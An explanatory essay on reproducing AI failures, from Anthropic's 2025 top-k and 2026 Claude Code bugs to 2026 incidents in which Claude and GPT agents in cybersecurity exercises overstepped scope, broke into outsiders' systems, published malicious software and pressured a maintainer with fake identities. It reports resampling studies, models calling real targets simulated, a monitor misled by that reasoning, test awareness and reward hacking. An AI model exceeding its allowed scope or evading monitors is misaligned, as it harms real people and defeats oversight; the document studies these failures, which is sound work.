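To avoid producing nonsense, Claude's servers draw only from the most likely tokens, usually enough of them to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Anthropic splits each model across many chips, so finding those tokens means sorting probabilities stored on different chips. To save time, the TPU servers used approximate top-k, a shortcut that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

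In December 2024, engineers noticed that the servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the server could drop the most likely one. By 11 August 2025, according to Anthropic, engineers had a short program that reproduced this mismatch. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and, believing they had fixed the root cause, took out the workaround.

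The workaround had also been hiding a worse fault, in which approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The engineers had followed the usual advice by reproducing a failure, explaining it and repairing the cause. But their reproduction showed only that rounding could make a token disappear, and didn't rule out other causes. They might have found the remaining fault by removing the workaround and comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort over many batch sizes.

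This fault was intermittent partly because the shortcut lacked batch invariance, so its result could change with the load on the server. The result also depended on which operations ran just before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, which made the fault a Heisenbug in Gray's terms. Even the short program that isolated the fault gave correct results when run on an ordinary processor instead of a TPU.

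Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the issue as resolved on 9 September, but three days later added that it also affected Opus 3. Engineers had noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the fault. They could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a sensible precaution. It remains unclear whether Sonnet 4 ever had the fault. The company then replaced the shortcut with an exact sort, which had become fast enough to use.

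Outsiders disagreed about whether better testing would have caught the error. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticises an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and points out that Anthropic's published example only prints the outputs. Broune, who led the software for one generation of TPUs at Google, believes that this compiler has the most comprehensive tests of any in machine learning, but notes that they still miss bugs. A unit test would have helped only if it ran on a TPU with one of the batch sizes and configurations that triggered the fault.

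### Why evaluations missed the decline

Before deploying a change, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group. These did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a long solution may correct itself and still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that grades only the answer would then count the solution as correct.

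The small share of affected traffic would also have made the decline hard to measure. If misrouted requests succeeded 20 percentage points less often than the rest, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points even in the worst hour. A test that bypassed the routing software could not have detected the routing fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

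Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the prompts they needed to rerun. They also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change in load balancing, but engineers didn't immediately link the two because the change was routine.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

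The faults of 2026 were in the software that connects Claude to a user's files and tools, mainly Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

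The second change introduced a bug that was much harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text but remove it after a period of inactivity, so a user who returned after an hour would have to wait while the server processed the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to shorten this wait by clearing old reasoning once when such a session resumed.

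The bug made Claude Code clear earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request had the server keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

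The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and staff who used Claude Code in their own work. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a pause could not trigger it.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

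Reading the code could have exposed the bug without waiting for an idle hour. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how often such a review would work.

### Removing the prompt one line at a time

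The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7. This model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations than before and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, a method known as ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

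Engineers can easily miss a drop of this size, or see one by chance when nothing has changed. If a model normally completes 80% of tasks, they need about 2,900 tasks with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. If they compare two prompts on 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse, but Anthropic did not publish the evaluation's size or how much its results normally vary. Removing one line had little downside, so the company did not need stronger evidence to act.

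Later evidence from a user is weaker. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after their announced removal. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits, and the output improved. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed several things at once, and nobody compared its results with a control.

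### Several faults that look like one

From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active in Claude Code, but they affected different people. A user who worked without long breaks would have noticed only the effort setting, and a user who had chosen high effort would have noticed only the bug. Together, their complaints looked like a general decline with no consistent symptom.

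When several faults occur close together, correct repairs look ineffective. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the caching bug continued for three more days, so complaints from people with long-idle sessions would have continued. The length limit took effect six days after engineers repaired the bug, and users could easily have thought that the old problem had returned. An engineer looking for a single cause might have rejected each correct explanation because none explained all the complaints.

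Specific reports are more useful because engineers can sort them by date, model, software version and type of session. Anthropic credited its users in both investigations, and in 2026 it singled out those who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, with less research and shallower reasoning. This was good evidence of a real change, but either lower effort or lost reasoning could have caused it. Comparing sessions before and after an idle hour would have helped to distinguish these causes.

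Anthropic's staff had also been using a different version of the program than customers had. The company has promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### OpenAI's search for a single cause

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, after it launched a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company assigned a team solely to propose possible causes and test them one by one. Neither staff use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off for selected users. When a flag is set differently for an engineer and a customer, that difference may be why the engineer cannot reproduce the customer's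 failure.

The team found several small faults but no large one that explained the complaints. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Codex also became less accurate when it summarised a long conversation several times to make room for more text. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

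The investigation missed at least one fault already in Codex. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) explains that, from October 2025, the public version of Codex deleted certain settings as it started up, before most of its logging had begun. Programs that Codex launched could then fail to find fast mathematical libraries and switch to slow ones without reporting an error. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

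OpenAI had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, where the fault first appeared, and had found no decline. Its test machines probably did not depend on the deleted settings. The fault occurred only on computers with a particular arrangement of software, so running the same version as customers was not enough to trigger it. On a computer with that arrangement, it was easy to reproduce. Fitch printed the settings from inside Codex, showed that they were empty, and reported the bug on 8 January 2026. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

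### A failure that needed a busy server

Other failures appear only under heavy load. *Scaling Pain*, a technical post by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is about garbled and repetitive replies from its GLM-5 models. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers could not reproduce these failures in a standard test environment. When they imitated live traffic and raised the load, the failures appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

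Zhipu used one group of machines to read prompts and another to write replies. When a request ended early, the second group could give that request's memory to a new request while the first group was still sending data for the old one. This timing was much less likely on a quiet server. Engineers changed the software to reuse memory only after the first group confirms that it has finished writing. The reported failure rate fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Both rates are far lower than the load test's, perhaps because the test was harsher than normal service.

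Zhipu also found a way to detect bad replies as they happened. Its servers speed up writing by guessing several tokens ahead and having the main model check the guesses. Text tended to be garbled when the model accepted very few guesses and repetitive when it accepted an unusually high share, so the servers now stop a reply when either measure passes a limit. This mitigates the problem and helps engineers find which requests to examine.

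Stray foreign or garbled characters came from a misconfigured speed-up at Anthropic, a restriction on tokens at OpenAI and a memory conflict at Zhipu. An engineer who reproduces the symptom in a test may therefore not have reproduced the fault that caused it.

### What session recorders cannot replay

A recorder such as Chawla and Koul's Chronicle, running on a customer's computer, could have captured strong evidence of all three Claude Code problems, because the requests contained the effort setting, the length limit and, after an idle hour, the instruction to discard earlier reasoning.

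Replaying the session might still have failed to trigger the caching bug. If a tool sends the recorded messages without the original pauses, the session is never idle for an hour, so the tool would have to reproduce the pause or set the program's clock forward. To test the repair, engineers would also have to let the live model continue from a point before the reasoning disappeared, because the recorded replies would show the same forgetfulness whether or not the repair worked.

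A recorder on the customer's side would have been much less useful for the faults of August 2025, which arose inside Anthropic's servers. It would have saved a reply with a Thai word, but not the server's configuration, the batch size or the operations that ran just before. Replaying that record would repeat the word without running the faulty code.

Customers may not know which model did the work. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which users could see only in detailed logs. A recorder has to save the model's name for every call, including calls by helper agents.

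Live replay also needs a disposable copy of the user's files, because some failures damage files. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 had sometimes deleted a user's home directory by mistake.

OpenAI's improved feedback command captures some of what a customer's recorder misses. According to Tibo, it let engineers trace a reported conversation through the company's systems to the exact hardware that produced the replies, and helped them sort more than 100 reports a day. They could then rerun the conversation on the same machine and on others to check whether the hardware mattered. But the command covers only conversations that users report, and identifying the machine does not recover the other requests it was processing at the time.

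## Can a harmful act by a language model agent be made to happen again?

Anthropic's engineers could search the software around the model for the Claude faults of 2025 and 2026. But a harmful act by an agent may be caused partly by the model's weights, and repeating the act under the original conditions could hurt someone.

In 2026 several agents acted against real people and companies during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September, involving seven runs by four Claude models. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They broke into outsiders' systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository. The UK AI Security Institute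 (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July after deliberately allowing internet access. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

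In July, after reading the transcripts, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after the experiments described below, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. A developer who had accepted the first explanation could have closed the internet connection and left the model unchanged.

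Both organisations restarted the models in situations copied from the incidents and had another language model write the replies that websites and tools would have given. They did this because a live rerun would have involved the real internet and real victims, and replaying the recorded actions would not have shown whether the model would choose them again.

### Restarting from a chosen action

In resampling, researchers cut a transcript just before an important action, give the model everything up to that point, and sample many continuations. A language model then checks whether the action recurs in each one. If researchers sample only the next turn, they need no simulated replies, because everything the model reads comes from the original run. For longer continuations, they need another model to simulate replies from the outside world.

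Resampling can show that an act is rare overall but common in a particular situation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access and found the six runs behind its first three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500, although the search missed some transcripts. But when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, the model went ahead on its next turn about 77% of the time.

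This rate depends on what counts as the same act. In another experiment from the same point, researchers let Mythos 5 continue for five turns and found actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs. The two figures measure different things, so neither is the probability of the incident.

An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the target machine shut down automatically. The model went looking for it and attacked an unrelated company's system, then recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of the runs, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

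The runs lasted only ten actions, which is too short to show what would have happened later. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the runs would have stopped within 120 actions. If a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, many runs might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Changing the evidence

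Resampling an unchanged transcript shows how often an act recurs, but not why. To test an explanation, researchers edit the part of the transcript they think mattered, resample, and compare the results with the original ones.

The internal model's decision to stop seems to have depended on seeing signs of a real company. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the share of runs in which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to 0%. That difference is small, but changing how the model's reasoning began had much larger effects. The model stopped in every run when researchers started its reasoning with a sentence asserting that the environment was real, in 14% of runs when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it asserted that the environment was simulated.

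Mythos 5 responded differently when researchers added technical signs that the internet was real, just as it was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only after researchers added a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of runs.

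Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns where researchers added a registration record for a long-established business. The model had already recognised the company as real but assumed it was allowed to attack. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. A firmer note from the user cut it to zero. A developer who saw only that both models had attacked outsiders might have given them the same remedy, although evidence that the target was real and evidence about permission had different effects.

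Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped immediately |
|---|---|
| Last item before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One model turn earlier | 55% |
| Two model turns earlier | 45% |
| Three model turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic interprets this as momentum, meaning that a model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue. But the experiment may exaggerate how quickly a reminder loses its effect, because the turns after an earlier reminder came from the original run, in which the model had received no reminder. The edited transcript therefore showed the model ignoring the reminder for up to three turns, although a real reminder would usually have made it stop at once.

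Another experiment suggests that the task itself contributed. Researchers told the internal model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a technical failure had made it impossible. When they restarted the model from the point where its target disappeared, it gave up within four turns in every run. When they restarted it from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so did not work.

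### Questioning a paused model

Researchers can also stop a transcript at any point, insert a question from a human and sample many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, even though it had more evidence by then that the internet was real.

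To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each reply from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly described incoming evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. Simple inability is therefore a poor explanation, but the comparison is uneven because researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the matter itself.

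The answers also depended on how researchers questioned the models. When researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers, but always withdrew the claim when researchers asked who had granted it. These answers are therefore weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, because it may have produced the explanation only when asked.

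Anthropic compared the answers with measurements of the models' internal activity. The comparison weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. One of the measurement tools describes internal activity in ordinary language, but its descriptions can include false details. Anthropic trusts the models' reasoning and answers more than resampling or the internal measurements, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting the reasoning and answers.

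### Editing the summary an agent carries forward

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context, the amount of text it can process at once. The software then replaces the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary describes a real person as a character in the exercise, the mistake can persist after the original evidence is gone.

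*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies AISI's most serious incident. The researchers compacted the transcript into a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then edited the summary. They then either resumed the task with simulated replies for up to 50 turns or asked the model about the maintainer. Editing the summary lets researchers add information without inserting it between old actions that do not fit it, but the new information can still contradict the plans in the summary.

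In every experiment, the researchers replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with more neutral and accurate wording. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of additions from 0 to 16.

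After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 additions. Preparing for another harmful action counted as continuing, so these were not 25 completed attacks.

Next, the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction was not a reliable safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally come from the system or the user, not from a summary. A model might give it more weight if it came from the system or the user.

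Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

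Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training the model to complete tasks caused it, but they didn't have enough information about that training to test this.

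### Simulating the whole exercise

Resampling from an old transcript starts after the model has misbehaved, so some of the later misconduct may come from the model continuing the pattern in the transcript. To find out whether a model would reach that point by itself, researchers have to re-create the exercise from an earlier stage.

Both organisations used internal versions of Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. The researchers write a description of the scenario, and the auditor simulates the network, the websites and any people the tested model contacts. The tested model issues commands as usual, but the auditor writes a plausible result for each one instead of running it. A grader later looks for harmful actions.

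Anthropic's main scenario was an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. A second set of scenarios tested whether models would try to leave a restricted environment during ordinary programming work.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios and tested eight models. Each scenario started with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The researchers divided a possible attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

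| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercise | Attempt to leave the restricted environment | Attempt to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
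| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 did badly in all three tests, which is good evidence that its conduct in the incidents was not a fluke. The individual percentages are much less informative. Mythos 5.1 did something harmful in a third of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of AISI's 300. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic also counted other acts, such as faking an identity. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out bad behaviour, in an exercise that had no permitted solution.

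Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 in AISI's real tests included at least one unsanctioned action. Those runs do not provide a clean rate for comparison. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs also had misconfigured instructions that made the challenge appear impossible within its rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

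A low rate can also come from a model's limitations. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 gave up on attacks mainly because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 did so mainly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Their shared rate of zero is therefore no reason to expect the same behaviour once the obstacles disappear. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may be too low for a different reason, since it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

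### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. In many of these episodes, a flaw made the task's intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation in these cases, which may have made it quicker to assume the same elsewhere. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which is hard to explain if training simply rewarded it.

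A change to the training mix is a more promising explanation. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish them, and the other was not. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much easier to use, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake.

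To test this, researchers took a checkpoint from halfway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the new model about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5, which started from the same checkpoint, about 4.1. This supports the explanation, but the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and random variation between training runs can also produce differences.

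Anthropic also suspects reward hacking as a cause. It built a simplified simulation of a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the simulated attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flawed rewards did in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

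Outsiders have few ways to check these results. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but resampling it requires access to the same model without its usual safeguards, and ordinary customers cannot get that access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Järviniemi and colleagues report that METR is also receiving AISI's transcripts.

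### Replaying the transcripts through a monitor

The recorded transcripts are better suited to testing monitors, which check an agent's actions for signs of danger. As in log replay of a driving component, the recorded input is valid only until the monitor first intervenes, after which researchers have to resample.

An Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A developer who relied on that monitor to confirm that the behaviour had stopped could have missed a recurrence.

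Another safeguard, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. Limited resampling suggested that Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. These tests cover known incidents, so they do not measure how well the safeguards would detect a new kind of harmful act.

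### When the model recognises the test

The main obstacle to reproducing these acts is that a model may recognise that a situation is artificial and behave differently in it. If the model concludes that the people and websites are fake, it may attack more freely than it would in real use. If it concludes that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues call the first conclusion "simulation awareness" and use "evaluation awareness" only for the second.

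Simulation awareness is an especially difficult problem here because mistaking reality for a simulation was part of the original failure. Mythos 5 was wrong to call the internet simulated during the incidents, but it would be right in a reproduction, so the simulation can reproduce the harmful act without the error that made it so serious. In 76% of the harmful runs of Anthropic's main scenario, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

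Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the edited summaries because the problem was so severe for that model. They kept it in the 100-scenario evaluation, where it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This may be partly because Astra recognised the simulation more often, but it could also be more able or more willing to attack.

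A model's written reasoning does not reveal everything it is aware of, so a developer cannot treat silence about being tested as proof that the model was unaware. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said the exercise was such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so 45% cannot be taken as the share of runs in which the model had already recognised the test.

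More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. The auditor has to invent websites, files and security certificates that stay consistent over hundreds of turns, and messages from its simulated people may read as if a language model wrote them. Cybersecurity exercises add another difficulty because their networks are normally artificial, which gives a model good reason to expect some simulation.

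### Why newer models did better

The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in both organisations' simulations. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training environments and more alignment training. In its simulations, the newer models were less likely to decide that the situation was fake, and less likely to do severe harm when they did decide this. The second difference is important because it can't be explained by Mythos 5 believing more often that it was in a simulation.

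Järviniemi and colleagues offer another explanation for the drop from Mythos 5's 60% to almost zero. The newer Claude models mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, and models that recognised such a test generally did not attack. The drop could therefore come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers do not think their evidence can separate these. Comparing only the runs in which a model never mentioned a test would help somewhat, but in some of those runs the model could still have been aware of the test without writing it down.

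To test models without simulated websites, Anthropic restarted the original transcripts just before the harmful decisions and sampled a single turn from various models, so all the evidence in front of them came from the real internet. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 75% to 85% of runs on each of three transcripts. Opus 5 always declined on the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time on the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never on the internal model's transcript.

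This makes a real improvement in Mythos 5.1 more plausible but does not prove it. The newer models were continuing another model's work, which they might judge more critically than their own, and one turn is too short to show whether they would have resumed the attack later. They could also have recognised the transcript as a test, even though its websites were real. At the point where the internal model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in only about 14% of ten-turn continuations, compared with the original 5.5%.

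### Whether misconduct in a simulation counts

If a model correctly recognises a simulation and then attacks a fictional person, nobody is hurt, and the model might have behaved well in reality. Anthropic accepts part of this defence. When details of the scenario reveal that it is simulated, Anthropic considers the model's conclusion justified and its conduct less concerning.

Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should still treat the misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure. In the incidents, models attacked real people while calling them simulated, so a model can harm real people even when it believes nobody is real. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the world is real could therefore misbehave during real work.

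The researchers gave each model a specified target, and attacking anyone else was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke that limit even if the model was right that its tool results were fabricated. A model that ignores limits whenever it suspects a simulation would be a poor choice for long unsupervised tasks, where it may be unable to check whether it is in one.

This reply is a convincing argument that the tendency exists, but a rate measured in simulation does not predict the rate in real use. Opus 5's 31% in Anthropic's exercise depends on an impossible task, an auditor looking for misconduct, and the model recognizing that it was in a simulation. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. Both investigations also cover mainly cybersecurity work without the usual safeguards.

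When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than misconduct would be. Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of its 300 runs across the 100 scenarios. If the runs had been independent and the model unaware of the test, this result would put its rate of such attempts in these scenarios below about 1%. But the later Claude models often suspected an alignment test, and more runs of the same scenarios would not show how Opus 5.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

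## Does patching a failure that was never reproduced create false assurance?

Developers often have to decide whether to change a system before anyone has made its failure happen again. They may have good reasons to go ahead, but the change can leave people more confident than the evidence justifies. The argument that it does so runs as follows:

1. Developers who have not reproduced a failure have no test that fails before the patch and passes after it.
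2. A rare failure can stay away for a long time by chance, so a quiet period after the patch is weak evidence that the patch worked.
3. When a company announces a fix, people relax their precautions and stop looking for the cause.
4. Therefore, patching a failure that nobody has reproduced creates false assurance.

The premise about tests has an exception, because engineers can sometimes find a fault by reading the code and see why a repair should work without triggering the failure. One of Anthropic's models found a Claude Code bug this way, though the bug appeared only after an idle hour. Reading helps much less when the fault is in a network's weights, which nobody can read in the same way. How far the premise about chance holds depends on how much the system runs. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate falls as more runs pass without a failure, so a chat service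 can learn more from one day without failures than a hospital can from a year.

A patch does not necessarily make people less cautious, because a company can release it and admit that it does not know the cause of the failure. In 2025 Anthropic reversed a change on Claude Sonnet 4 and disclosed that it had never reproduced the fault on that model, which gave customers little reason for false confidence. A patch creates false assurance only if the company claims more than it knows, or if other people infer more from the patch than the company claimed.

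### Why developers patch first

A failure keeps harming people while engineers look for its cause. Suppose a service fails once a day, and engineers need 20 days to reproduce the failure and repair it properly. They also have a patch they could install today, with a 50% chance of working. If they wait, users will experience 20 failures. If they install the patch and keep investigating, users will experience 10 on average. If they install it and stop investigating, users will experience about 180 on average over a year, because there is a 50% chance the patch does nothing. Patching first is best here, as long as the search continues.

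The example assumes that the patch does no damage and doesn't slow the search. A patch that makes a failure rarer without removing it also makes the failure harder to reproduce, so engineers should keep a working copy of the old version.

Some failures are too dangerous to reproduce. On 20 April 2026, an empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its service the same day when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It could do this without knowing whether the car had misjudged the water or made a bad decision about it, because a car that stays away from flooded roads is safe from both mistakes.

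Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA kept the same distinction when it acknowledged the recall, and told the company it still had to describe the remedy. The distinction is useful for any incident, because it lets engineers limit the damage at once while keeping the case open until they have dealt with the cause.

A mitigation protects people only in the situations it covers. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could identify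 and address the root causes.

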